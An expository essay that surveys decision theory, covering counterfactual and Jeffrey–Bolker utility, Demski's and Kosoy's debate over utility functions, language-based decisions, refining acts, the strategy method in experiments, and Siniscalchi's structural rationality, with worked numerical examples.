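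Their main theorem applies the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to complete descriptions, each of which includes the decision, its outcome and the outcomes that all the alternatives would have had. An agent's preferences over probability distributions on these descriptions are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy the independence axiom, exactly when she maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility. This reduces to standard utility if she also satisfies one more axiom, which requires her to be indifferent between two distributions when the decision, the relevant background facts and the chances of each actual outcome are the same, even if the alternatives would have had different outcomes.

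Coherent preferences can look incoherent if we describe only the actual outcomes. Suppose option *a* pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, *b* pays 1, 6 or 8, and *c* pays 3, 5 or 7, all independently. An agent wants only to do better than she would have done with the alternative. She chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, since each wins with probability 5/9. Her preferences seem cyclic only because we have treated *a* as the same prospect in both choices. In the full description, she values "*a* when the alternative was *b*" at 5/9 and "*a* when the alternative was *c*" at 4/9.

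This shows that an observer can misjudge a consistent agent by recording too little. But if she considers only the current pair each time, someone could still exploit her by charging a small fee to swap *c* for *b*, *b* for *a* and *a* for *c* again. She is safe if she compares each option with both of the others, because each then scores 5/9 + 4/9 = 1 and she has no reason to swap. Koch and colleagues prove that choices are always transitive when the agent evaluates options against one fixed set in this way, although her preference between two options may then depend on a third that she can't choose.

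To obtain a unique utility function, they require the agent to compare the same policy in different populations and to rank policies that treat exactly those patients who would benefit. No doctor could carry out such a policy without knowing what would happen under both treatments. These comparisons involve something like the impossible acts that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Data on actual patients can't settle all the relevant probabilities, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug. We can always estimate the agent's expected utility from the results of each treatment only if her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's outcome. With just two treatments, a utility of that kind leads to the same choices as some standard utility, so it can't represent the doctor's special concern to do no harm.

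## Agents that reason without complete worlds (2009–2025)

Koch and colleagues use descriptions that contain even more than Savage's states. The commuter has never thought through such a description, yet she knows she would rather it didn't rain. Is the value she gives to rain an average of the values she gives to complete worlds, or can she value rain without valuing complete worlds?

Bolker's algebra contains no worlds, and the averaging rule only relates the values of propositions to one another. But we can easily put worlds back. If the propositions are subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, a result in measure theory called the Radon–Nikodym theorem supplies a function u on the points of the interval such that

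des(A) = ∫_A u dP / P(A),

which is the average of u over A. So the agent always ranks propositions as if she had started from the values of worlds. (Her ranking doesn't fix the value of any one world, since changing u at a single point changes no average.) The real disagreement is about whether she must be able to value worlds before she can value rain.

### Utility functions on physical worlds

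In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, worlds are possible physical configurations of the universe, a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on these worlds, and a computer program could calculate the function's values. Demski doesn't recall seeing anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he expects that many people assume a good part of it.

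Suppose the universe consists of quarks and the commuter cares about staying dry. Her utility function then has to identify dry commuters from the positions of quarks. If physicists decide that the universe consists of vibrating strings instead, she needs a new function, even though she dislikes rain as much as before. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions about raincoats and propositions about quarks have the same standing. She infers both from experience, and can value the ones about raincoats without translating them into ones about quarks.

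This is a good objection to basing utility on physics, but not to using worlds in general. Savage's states only have to specify the facts that come up in the model, such as whether each of his dozen eggs is good or rotten, and an egg is one or the other whatever it turns out to be made of.

### A button that may never be pressed

Demski's other objection concerns computability. Suppose we describe a world by an endless string of zeros and ones. A utility function is *computable* if a program can read the string, print a number as close to the utility as we like, and stop. The program reads only finitely many digits before it stops, so all the remaining digits together can barely change the utility.

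Requiring utility to be computable excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if she ever presses a certain button and −10 if she never does. We can write her history as a string such as 0001…, with a 1 on the day she presses it. A program that looks for the 1 will find it if there is one, but will run forever if there isn't. After a million zeros the utility could still be either 10 or −10, so the program can't safely print anything.

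The agent can still work out the value of her prospects each day. If the probability that she will never press the button is *q*, they are worth 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*. Suppose she gives "never" a probability of 0.1 at the start, and gives pressing on day *n* a probability of 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ. These are the values as the days go by without a press:

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Value of her prospects |
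|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −2.80 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −9.83 |

She can compute each row in a few lines of arithmetic, without evaluating an endless history. As Demski notes, an agent like this would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less.

The problem is worse if she is certain that she will press it some day, because waiting is then also worth 10 every day, so she may wait forever. And if waiting brings a small benefit, there may be no best plan. For example, if pressing on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n*, each day is better than the one before, but never pressing is still the worst outcome.

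Demski would prefer to base the agent's expectations on *logical induction*. This method revises probabilities, including those of unproved mathematical claims, so that nobody can too easily exploit them by betting. An agent that used it could also put off pressing forever while always expecting to press later. Demski considers this a coherent mistake, though people might strongly object to it in a system they had built.

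In a review of the essay, Kosoy accepts that tying preferences to physics is a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and prove something about how such an agent should act. Kosoy also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, for example, keeps them and changes how the agent takes expected values, although this has its own drawbacks.

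Kosoy doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and gives an example in which even the daily calculation fails. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a coin for each digit, and presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day by trying all the possibilities, because a program can read only finitely many digits in *n* steps. But the probability that the button is *ever* pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to every desired accuracy. Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds, but we can't tell how close they are. So the value of the agent's prospects, 10 − 20*q*, is also uncomputable.

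In a later comment, Demski explains that he had combined three separate points: we can define beliefs directly on events, we can define utilities the same way, and uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. The button example supports only the third point, and Kosoy's example weakens that support. The case for valuing partial descriptions directly therefore depends mostly on the argument about physics, and it doesn't answer Kosoy's question of where an agent's propositions come from.

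### Finding out which consequences matter to someone

Savage takes both states and consequences as given. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2019) still take the states as given but show how an observer could discover the consequences.

They wanted a model that could describe several people at once. In Savage's omelet example, the condition of the last egg is part of the state of the world for the cook, but for the shopkeeper who sold it, selling a good egg or a rotten one is an act. A model that contains both people needs states that specify what everybody does, and therefore the outcome. Aumann used such states in 1987 but took the players' probabilities from Savage, who had derived them for states that do not specify the agent's own act.

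Samet and Schmeidler's example is Eve, who has submitted a paper to a journal. The journal will accept it, reject it or ask for a revision, and she cares about nothing else. She can still rank other events by how pleased she would be to learn of them. She may hope that Alice and not Bob is the editor, because Alice is more likely to accept the paper. The desirability of an event A is the expected utility of the consequences given A:

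des(A) = Σ u(c) · P(c | A), summing over the consequences c.

To find the consequences, the observer looks for an event whose value to Eve stays the same however much more she learns, but differs from the value of some broader event. "The paper is accepted" qualifies, because "accepted, with Alice as editor" is just as good and "accepted or rejected" is worse. "Alice is the editor" doesn't, because learning that Alice accepted the paper would be better news. Parts of a consequence, such as "accepted, with Alice as editor", also qualify, so the observer should take the largest event that does. He also merges any two consequences that Eve values equally. Savage's observer can't check his list of consequences this way.

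The formal model still starts from a finite set of consequences, which restricts it to agents for whom further detail eventually stops mattering. If every extra detail about cramp or drowning slightly changed the value for a swimmer, she would have no consequences in this sense, although Jeffrey's theory could describe her.

Samet and Schmeidler prove that seven axioms hold exactly when some probability measure and utility function give Eve's ranking by the formula above. Two of the axioms closely resemble Bolker's averaging and impartiality. Samet and Schmeidler don't need Bolker's continuity axiom, and they identify null events from the ranking instead of removing them beforehand. But Eve ranks only non-null events, so she still can't rank a disbelieved event.

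As in Bolker's theory, several pairs of probabilities and utilities usually fit one ranking. Suppose Eve considers rejection, revision and acceptance equally probable and gives them utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 produce the same ranking, because every desirability V becomes 3V/(1 + 2V), which preserves the order. With the second pair, Eve is more optimistic about the paper but gains less from an acceptance instead of a revision. An observer who knows only her ranking can't tell which pair is hers. He can still find out how probable she thinks it is that Alice is the editor, given that the journal accepts the paper, because the ranking determines probabilities conditional on a consequence.

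To make the probabilities unique, Samet and Schmeidler give Eve a separate desirability ranking for each of many acts. Having Alice as editor can then lead to acceptance under one act and rejection under another, so the observer can separate how probable this event is from how good it is. But the acts must include every function from states to consequences that gives each consequence some chance, which reintroduces acts that nobody could perform.

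### Actions described in words

Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, derive the states as well. They extend Blume, Easley and Halpern's theory, in which an agent chooses among instructions such as "if the economy is healthy, do this, otherwise do that". In the new theory, actions are also descriptions. For example, a policy-maker can choose "make it true that the minimum wage is $15" or leave things as they are. The description of the wage increase does not specify whether businesses will close or workers will lose their jobs, and people may fill in these details differently.

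A state is a list of which basic claims in the agent's language are true. If the commuter's language contains only "it rains" and "there is a strike", there are four states. These are complete only relative to her vocabulary. To interpret an instruction to make φ true, she goes from each state *s* to the nearest state *c*(*s*, φ) in which φ holds. The value of the instruction is

Σ P(s) · u(c(s, φ)).

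This is like Lewis's imaging, and it gives a new answer to the question about partial descriptions. From any given state, the value of "the minimum wage is $15" is the value of the one way the agent thinks it would come true, not an average over all the ways it could be true.

An observer can infer what the policy-maker expects from her preferences. Suppose that, given how things are now, she is indifferent between "raise the wage" and "raise the wage, with job losses", but not between "raise the wage" and "raise the wage, without job losses". Then she expects job losses. In general, state X is at least as near as state Y if she is indifferent between bringing about "X or Y" and bringing about X. This test cannot distinguish how near X and Y are if she finds them equally good. It also does not work for starting points to which she gives probability zero.

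The main axiom, *cancellation*, compares collections of instructions. Here is a simple case, where A, B, C and D are things she might do:

| Instruction | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | C | D |
| 3 | A | D |
| 4 | C | B |

Instructions 1 and 2 together contain the same actions for each kind of weather as instructions 3 and 4. So if she likes 1 at least as much as 3, she must like 4 at least as much as 2. Both comparisons depend on whether B is better than D in dry weather, so this case of cancellation amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle.

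A further axiom in *Language-based Decisions* applies to situations described as fully as the language allows. It implies that, in such a situation, bringing about "A or B" is either exactly as good as bringing about A or exactly as good as bringing about B. Under Jeffrey's averaging, if A and B differ in value, the value of "A or B" lies strictly between theirs. A policy-maker who thinks that raising the wage has a 50 per cent chance of causing job losses violates this axiom, unless her language has another sentence, perhaps "employers are ready to automate", that determines whether jobs will be lost.

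In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), Bjorndahl and Halpern need only cancellation, because they no longer require the agent to pick the nearest state. They also allow plans with several steps, such as calling a friend and then walking to the café, or walking there first and calling if it's closed. Cancellation makes the agent treat logically equivalent descriptions alike, so she can react differently to "every citizen must earn at least $15 an hour" and "every employer must pay at least $15 an hour" only if her language treats these as separate basic claims. According to *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), Ahn and Ergin captured such effects in 2010 by treating a description as a way of dividing up a given set of states.

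These theorems partly answer Kosoy's question about language, but they are less helpful for finding out what the agent believes. In the 2021 construction, each state also records what was true before the action, and utility can depend on this record. We can therefore double the probability of one starting point and halve the utility of everything the agent could reach from it (adjusting the other starting points to match) without changing her ranking. So the observer can learn what the agent thinks raising the wage would do, but not how likely she thinks it is that the economy is healthy.

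### Leaving out what the agent rules out

The 2025 essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes two requirements for a model of an agent. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself, such as "I will take the bus" or "at noon I will be fairly sure that it's raining". *Austerity* excludes any proposition she is certain is false. Savage's theory fails the first requirement because its states don't include the agent's own choice, and fails the second because it includes impossible acts. The essay defends Jeffrey and Bolker's theory on the grounds that it can meet both.

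A critic of the essay pointed out that propositions about oneself can cause trouble. In the critic's example, someone picks one of two envelopes on each of seven days and then forgets doing so. On the first day chance decides which envelope holds $100, and from then on the money is in the envelope she didn't pick the day before. She can't choose at random. If she thinks the envelopes equally likely and always picks the left one, she wins at most once. If she concludes that the money is usually on the right and picks the right-hand envelope every day, it is usually on the left. Any probability she gives to "today the money is on the left" becomes inaccurate once she acts on it. The essay's defenders reply that the theory represents whatever probability she has and doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

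The two requirements can also conflict. The commuter is certain that there will be no strike but can easily imagine one, so her model would have to include strikes to satisfy richness and leave them out to satisfy austerity. If we leave them out, we can't use the model to ask what she would do in a strike.

The defenders answer that remarks about rejected options often hold lessons for later choices, and this answer works well in their own example. Someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other empty. After choosing the wrong room, she says, "I should have gone into the other one." If the rooms in the next round are likely to be similar, the useful part of her remark is a lesson about which one to enter next. She doesn't need to value an event she now knows didn't happen. The defenders admit that this doesn't work for every counterfactual.

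It works badly for a surprise that can happen only once. Suppose that Ann and Bob play the entry game a single time. Bob is certain that Ann will stay out, and she does, because she expects that he would choose blue if she entered. Nobody learns from an entry that never happened, and there is no later round in which to use a lesson. But Ann still has to predict Bob's response before she chooses. If she did enter, Bob would have to choose a colour at once, using a model that doesn't include her entry.

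The defenders could say that Bob should have given her entry a tiny probability instead of being certain. This is often good advice, but it changes his beliefs instead of describing someone who is certain. Marciano Siniscalchi's theory offers another solution by letting an event be implausible without being null.

### Splitting a coarse description

So far we have assumed that the agent has all her propositions and their values. Work on *unawareness*, including papers by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo from 2009 onwards, studies players who haven't thought of every available action. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask when it is worth pausing to think of more options. They use Jeffrey and Bolker's theory because every more detailed version of an act is a proposition in the full algebra, though their agent starts with only a small part of it.

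A *refinement* splits an act A into two more specific acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". The agent then gives them values u₁ and u₂, and decides how probable B₁ is given A, which we can call *q*. Beforehand she doesn't know what these numbers will be, but she has expectations about them. London and Mohseni's *refinement reflection principle* requires that

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

so the present value of the act must equal the value she expects it to have after more thought. If she expected to think less of the train after considering it carefully, she should think less of it now. This gives a coarse value a role of its own, as a forecast of finer judgements that she hasn't made yet. The commuter who forgot about her umbrella may change her value for a rainy day, but she shouldn't be able to predict in which direction.

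Suppose that taking the train is worth 8 to her, which is more than any alternative, and she has never considered which carriage to sit in. She thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the front and rear carriages will both turn out to be worth 8, and a 1/2 chance that one will be worth 10 and the other 6. If she is equally likely to sit in either, the average is 8 in both cases, as the principle requires. But once she has seen the difference she can choose the better carriage, so she can expect

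1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 9.

London and Mohseni prove that refining an agent's best available act into two more specific versions always has a positive expected gain if thinking has no disutility and she thinks the versions may differ in value. If each refinement has a disutility and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the disutility. With expected gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and a disutility of 0.3, she should refine twice. She can allow for acts she hasn't thought of by starting with an act called "something else" and splitting that.

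The proof is short and convincing, but it assumes that the agent can choose between the finer acts. The commuter can choose a carriage but not whether she arrives on time, so splitting "take the train" into "take the train and arrive on time" and "take the train and arrive late" doesn't let her pick the better one. Jeffrey's algebra contains both kinds of split without distinguishing them, which was one of Mongin and Baccelli's complaints about it.

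London and Mohseni also consider someone who doesn't know how to weigh two values, such as honesty and compassion, against each other. A more specific version of an act may turn out to be best by both values, and then she doesn't have to weigh them. They prove that this outcome has a positive probability, but the theorem assumes that she already gives some probability to such cases, so it adds little to the example.

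### Dividing an orange

An arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and both want it. As long as they think only of sharing "the orange", whatever one gains the other loses. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each cares about nothing else, both can have everything they want. Their original rankings were correct but incomplete, and an observer who recorded only those rankings would have concluded that their interests were completely opposed.

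London and Mohseni prove a general result about *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In their model, one player splits an act into two versions, and both players' payoffs may change by amounts that average to zero. London and Mohseni conclude that we should expect the players' combined payoff in the best equilibrium to rise above zero, because both may prefer the same version and ignore the other version. A higher total doesn't mean that each player gains. The result doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely we describe the moves. The proof also relies on assumptions missing from the theorem's statement, including that changes good for one player aren't, on average, bad for the other.

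For bargaining, they make the stronger claim that both sides should expect to gain. They use *Nash bargaining*, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Splitting the orange into seeds and rind makes more agreements possible, and the proof assumes that this can't lower either side's payoff in the selected agreement. But Nash bargaining doesn't have this property in general, and we can construct a counterexample to the theorem.

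Suppose that a share *x* of either part has value 0.4 + 0.6*x* to anyone who wants that part, as long as the share is at least a tenth (for smaller shares the value drops quickly to zero). If they simply halve the orange, each gets 0.7. Now it turns out that the baker cares only about the rind, while the arborist gives the rind a weight of 0.8 and the seeds a weight of 0.2. The arborist gets all the seeds. If he also gets a share *x* of the rind, the product of their payoffs is

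(0.52 + 0.48x)(1 − 0.6x),

which is largest when *x* is about 0.29. The arborist then gets 0.66 and the baker 0.825. The arborist would have done better if they had never distinguished the seeds from the rind.

To meet the theorem's other conditions, we can suppose that the opposite case, with seeds and rind exchanged, was equally likely beforehand. The arborist gets 0.66 in that case too, so he should expect to lose from the refinement. (The theorem requires values that curve slightly instead of following straight lines, but a small enough curve doesn't change the result.)

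If the two parts of the orange are equally valuable in this way, we can restore the result by assuming that each person was equally likely to end up in either position. Halving everything is still possible after the refinement, so the largest product of payoffs is at least 0.7 × 0.7. Two payoffs with at least that product add up to at least 1.4, so someone equally likely to get either can expect at least 0.7.

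## Finding out what an agent would do after an event it disbelieves (2022–2026)

An observer may want to know what the commuter would do in a strike that she is certain won't happen. In expected utility theory, she is indifferent between plans that differ only in what she would do in a strike, so she has no reason to report one rather than another. A more detailed description doesn't help the observer, although it can show that two people want different parts of an orange. He could wait for a strike and watch her, but if she is right, it won't happen.

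In a game, the players' own moves can also prevent an experimenter from checking their beliefs. In the entry game, Ann can stay out for a certain 2 or enter and try to match Bob's colour. If they match, each gets 3 for their own favourite colour (red for Ann, blue for Bob) and 1 for the other's. Suppose Ann stays out because she expects Bob to choose blue, and Bob would also expect blue from her if she entered. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) uses this game to explain why an experimenter can't check either belief with ordinary bets.

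To learn what Bob would expect if Ann entered, the experimenter could wait until she enters and then offer him a bet on her colour, but she never enters. The experimenter could instead ask at the start for Bob's probability that she will enter and choose blue, and divide it by his probability that she will enter. This ratio is undefined because both probabilities are zero.

Ann's belief about Bob raises a different problem, because she doesn't think it at all unlikely that he would choose blue. But a bet on his choice pays out only if he gets to choose, and he won't, since she is about to stay out. She knows that nobody will settle the bet, so she doesn't care which side she takes.

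The experimenter could force Ann to enter, perhaps only occasionally, but this might change the beliefs he wants to measure. In the original game, Bob may infer from her entry that she is aiming for 3, and so choose red. If she can't stay out, he can't infer anything from her entry. Ann might therefore expect red in the original game and blue in the altered one.

### Asking for a complete strategy

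Experimental economists often use the *strategy method*, in which subjects choose in advance what they will do at every point they might reach. The experimenter then carries out whichever choices turn out to be needed and pays the subjects accordingly. In the alternative, *direct response*, subjects decide only when their turn comes.

Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace the strategy method to an article that Reinhard Selten published in 1967. Selten's subjects first played the game, then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later experimenters have dropped the initial play, discussion and revision, and ask only for subjects' conditional choices.

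The strategy method produces much more data than direct response. In one experiment from 2002, the first player could choose 550 for each player or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only 5 of the 66 first players let the second player choose. The strategy method yielded 66 answers from second players instead of the five that direct response would have yielded.

But the method gives a second player a reason to answer carefully only if she thinks her first player might pass the decision on. She has something at stake if she thinks that one first player in thirteen will do so. If she is certain that hers won't, she expects 550 whatever she writes, so expected utility theory gives her no reason to write what she would really do, though she may still do so.

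Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of direct response with the strategy method, in which people choose in advance. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. The clearest pattern was that people punished less under the strategy method. All five studies that compared punishment or the rejection of unfair offers pointed in this direction. In an experiment of their own, one player announced what she intended to do and could then break her word, and the other could pay to punish her. When the first player had lied and then made the unfavourable choice, 56 per cent of the others punished her under direct response and 28 per cent under the strategy method. When she had honestly announced the unfavourable choice, the figures were 27 and 12 per cent. In another experiment, 42 per cent of subjects used a cheap punishment against a selfish player under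 direct response, and nobody did under the strategy method.

In all four comparisons that found a clear difference, subjects made at most two choices in advance. This is surprising because one might expect a long list of hypothetical choices to cause more trouble than a short one. Brandts and Charness treat the finding cautiously because they had few studies.

They also knew of no case in which a treatment had an effect under the strategy method but not under direct response, which would make the strategy method a fairly safe way to test for effects. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, are less confident. The two methods are equivalent if players care only about the money, but a player's choice at one point may affect how she feels about what happens at another. For example, she might enjoy having promised to reject stingy offers even if she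 then receives a generous one. Chen and Schonger warn that the resulting bias could be severe, and in an earlier draft Chen reported that it could be as large as the effects under study and even reverse their direction.

The largest recent comparison, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), is more reassuring. In its online experiment, over 8,000 participants played either a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first or a small ultimatum game, in which the second player accepts or rejects an offer. Second players were about equally likely to reward cooperation and reject unfair offers under both methods. They were less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers under the strategy method, which suggests they made fewer mistakes.

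The experiment also gave second players information to vary what they believed about first players. Chen and Roel (2019), in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, explained why when they registered the design. If people simply want to be kind to those who are kind to them, their earlier expectations shouldn't affect a direct response, because they have already seen what the other player did. Those expectations could affect an answer given in advance, since the player has nothing else to base it on.

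None of these experiments can show whether the strategy method works for an event that never happens, because such an event produces no direct responses to compare with the advance choices. To trust answers about these events, we need a theory of why people would answer truthfully.

### Comparing plans under nearby beliefs

Siniscalchi provides such a theory by changing what a rational player prefers before the game begins. He starts from her conditional probability system and, as Myerson did, considers sequences of ordinary probability measures that approach it. In each sequence, which he calls a *perturbation*, all the measures give positive probability to every event she might observe, and their conditional probabilities converge to her conditional beliefs.

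A strategy is *structurally rational* if, under some perturbation, it is optimal for every measure in the sequence. Siniscalchi proves that this holds exactly when no alternative is robustly better. An alternative, which may be a random mixture of strategies, is robustly better if it eventually has a higher expected payoff under *every* perturbation.

Bob is certain that Ann will stay out, and certain that she would choose blue if she entered. In a perturbation, the *k*th measure gives her entry a small positive probability eₖ, and gives red a probability qₖ if she enters. As *k* grows, both shrink to zero. Planning to choose blue is better for Bob than planning to choose red by

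eₖ × [3(1 − qₖ) − qₖ] = eₖ × (3 − 4qₖ).

This is positive whenever qₖ is below 3/4, however small eₖ is. So before Ann moves, Bob strictly prefers to plan for blue, even though he is certain he won't have to choose a colour.

Selten used a similar idea in 1975 for his *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, in which players allow for small mistakes by others. His concept requires a single sequence of mistakes to justify everything a player might do, whereas structural rationality allows different perturbations to justify different strategies. A player can therefore account for unexpected events without a theory of how they come about.

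Siniscalchi also proves that a structurally rational strategy is optimal, given the player's beliefs at the time, at every turn that her own strategy allows her to reach. The converse holds too, except in games with certain ties between payoffs. Structural rationality therefore mostly agrees with the usual theory about how people play, but unlike that theory, it gives players definite preferences in advance, which an experimenter can use.

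### Bets that the experimenter can always settle

To measure the players' beliefs, Siniscalchi adds a first stage to the game. Ann and Bob each report the strategy they intend to follow and choose between two bets, without seeing what the other has done. The experimenter then picks one player at random. That player plays the original game against the experimenter, who follows the other player's reported strategy.

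The player who isn't picked gets a fixed payment. The one who is picked gets one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3: her payoff from playing the game, her payoff from the bet, or a small bonus if her moves were consistent with the strategy she reported.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether Bob would give blue a probability above 0.6 if Ann entered. Bob can choose a bet that pays 1 if Ann's reported strategy is to enter and choose blue, or one that pays 0.6 if her reported strategy is to enter, whatever the colour. Neither pays anything if she reported that she would stay out. Under the *k*th measure of a perturbation, the bet on blue is better by

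eₖ × [(1 − qₖ) − 0.6].

So Bob takes it if his probability of blue given entry is above 0.6, and takes the other if his probability is below 0.6. The experimenter can narrow down Bob's probability by changing the 0.6.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who is certain that Ann will stay out would value both bets at zero. Siniscalchi shows that the usual requirement of acting optimally at every turn doesn't remove this indifference. He describes a sequential equilibrium in which Bob is certain that Ann would choose blue if she entered, but turns down the bet on blue for one that pays only 0.5. Bob can do this because he has to choose his bet at the start, when he is certain that neither will pay.

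The experimenter can also offer Ann a bet on Bob's reported strategy. Staying out no longer cancels the bet, because Bob has reported a colour whether or not she enters. This works only if Bob reports the colour he would choose, and the bonus gives him a reason to do so. If he reports red but would choose blue, he loses the bonus whenever the experimenter picks him and Ann's reported strategy has her enter. He is certain that she has not reported such a strategy, but as a structurally rational player he still prefers the report that would earn the bonus if she had.

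Siniscalchi's main theorem covers all finite games in which players remember what they have done and seen. If players believe the same things about each other's reports as they would about each other's moves in the original game, the first stage doesn't change which strategies are structurally rational. The players' reports match their play, and their bets show whether their conditional probabilities are above or below the number the experimenter chose. Without the bets, the procedure is a version of the strategy method in which players have a reason to answer truthfully. The experimenter can also add bets to measure what players believe about each other's beliefs.

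The procedure can therefore reveal what Ann expects of Bob, and whether she is right, without anyone having to enter. But it relies on Bob being structurally rational. If he sees nothing at stake in an event he is certain won't happen, he may answer at random, and a single answer wouldn't show that he had done so.

### An event that nobody would pay to bet on

Which preferences amount to structural rationality? Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, answers this for a single agent who ranks Savage's acts and who might observe any of a finite number of events. His central concept is the *implausible event*, one on which the agent won't accept any loss to place a bet. Formally, N is implausible if, for all consequences *x*, *y* and *z* such that she prefers *y* to *z*,

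she prefers *y* for certain to "*x* if N, and *z* otherwise".

Let *y* be a penny, *z* nothing and *x* a million pounds. If the commuter finds a strike implausible, she would rather have the penny than a ticket that pays a million if there is a strike, and raising the payout to a billion wouldn't change her choice. But she prefers a free ticket to no ticket, which shows that the strike isn't null in Savage's sense.

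The commuter gives a strike no positive probability, yet she cares what she would get if it happened. Savage's theory doesn't allow this combination. The combination also offers a reply to the demand that a model leave out whatever the agent has ruled out, since the commuter hasn't ruled out a strike if she cares what she would get in one.

### A car maker with two long shots

Siniscalchi's main example is a car maker in the early 2000s that could research electric cars with batteries, electric cars with fuel cells, or neither. It is virtually certain that neither technology will work. A subsidy covers some or all of the cost of researching the first technology, and after learning whether that one works, the firm can pay to research the other as well. Here are four of its plans, with made-up profits, when the subsidy covers the whole cost of the first project:

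| Plan | Neither works | Only fuel cells work | Only batteries work | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do no research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research batteries; build them if they work | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Research batteries; if they work, research fuel cells too | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Research fuel cells; build them if they work | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose that the firm would still be certain that fuel cells don't work if it learned that batteries did, and the other way round.

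First, let the subsidy be partial, so that a failed first project costs the firm 1. If batteries work with probability *b*, researching them and building them if they work is worth

10b − (1 − b) = 11b − 1.

The value of *b* shrinks to zero in every perturbation, so the plan's value approaches −1 and the firm prefers to do no research. A larger profit wouldn't change this preference. If success were worth a million, the plan would be worth having only while *b* was above about one in a million, and *b* eventually falls below that in every perturbation. The same reasoning applies to fuel cells.

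If the first project is free, the same plan is worth 10*b*. Every measure in a perturbation gives a positive probability to batteries working, because the firm might observe this, so the plan is always worth more than 0. The firm therefore strictly prefers researching batteries to doing nothing, and the same reasoning applies to fuel cells.

The firm's preferences also reveal what it would do if batteries turned out to work. Let *r* be the probability that fuel cells work given that batteries do. Going on to research fuel cells is then worth 8(1 − r) + 14r = 8 + 6r, and building batteries is worth 10, so going on is better if *r* is above 1/3. Since *r* approaches zero in every perturbation, the firm strictly prefers the plan that stops at batteries. If it instead thought *r* was 1/2, going on would be worth 11 and it would prefer that plan. An observer can therefore learn something about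 *r* from the firm's choice today, even though the firm is certain that it will never have to make the later decision.

But the firm can't rank researching only batteries against researching only fuel cells. Each plan is worth 10 times the probability that its technology works. In one perturbation, this probability is 1/(*k* + 1) for batteries and 1/(*k* + 1)² for fuel cells. At *k* = 99, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000, so batteries are the better project. Another perturbation swaps the two probabilities, so fuel cells are better. Both perturbations fit the firm's beliefs, because those cover what would follow if one technology worked, but not which is more likely to work.

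The firm isn't indifferent. If it were, a slightly higher profit from batteries would be enough to make it choose them. Here even a profit of 1,000 wouldn't be enough, because in the second perturbation 1,000/(k + 1)² eventually falls below 10/(k + 1).

A second car maker's beliefs do settle which technology to research. If batteries worked, it would give fuel cells a probability of 1/2 of working, and if fuel cells worked, it would be certain that batteries did too. Batteries are therefore twice as likely to work as both technologies together, and both together are as likely to work as fuel cells. In every perturbation, the ratio of the probability that batteries work to the probability that fuel cells work approaches 2, so this firm strictly prefers to research batteries. It can compare the two events because both include the case where both technologies work, and it would give that case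 positive probability after learning that either one worked.

### The axioms that have to give way

Siniscalchi begins with a standard set of axioms for expected utility, as stated by Peter Fishburn in 1970, and looks for the smallest change that allows such firms. Preferences remain transitive, and mixing two acts with the same third act never changes the preference between them. This *independence* axiom implies Savage's sure-thing principle, so we can still define preference given an event as Savage did. Replacing an act's consequences with ones at least as good still cannot make the act worse.

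One axiom he has to weaken is *negative transitivity*. It requires that an agent who doesn't prefer *f* to *g*, and doesn't prefer *g* to *h*, also doesn't prefer *f* to *h*. This is reasonable if having no preference between two options always means they are roughly equal in value, but the first car maker sometimes has no preference because it can't compare the options. Let *f* pay 2 if batteries work, *h* pay 1 if batteries work, and *g* pay 1 if fuel cells work. The firm can't rank *g* against *f* or *h*, but it prefers *f* to *h*.

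The other is continuity, which lexicographic theories also weaken. The firm prefers "1 for certain" to *f*, and *f* to *h*. Continuity would require some mixture of "1 for certain" and *h* to be worse than *f*. But the firm values even a one-in-a-billion chance of "1 for certain" more than any such bet on batteries, so no mixture is worse than *f*.

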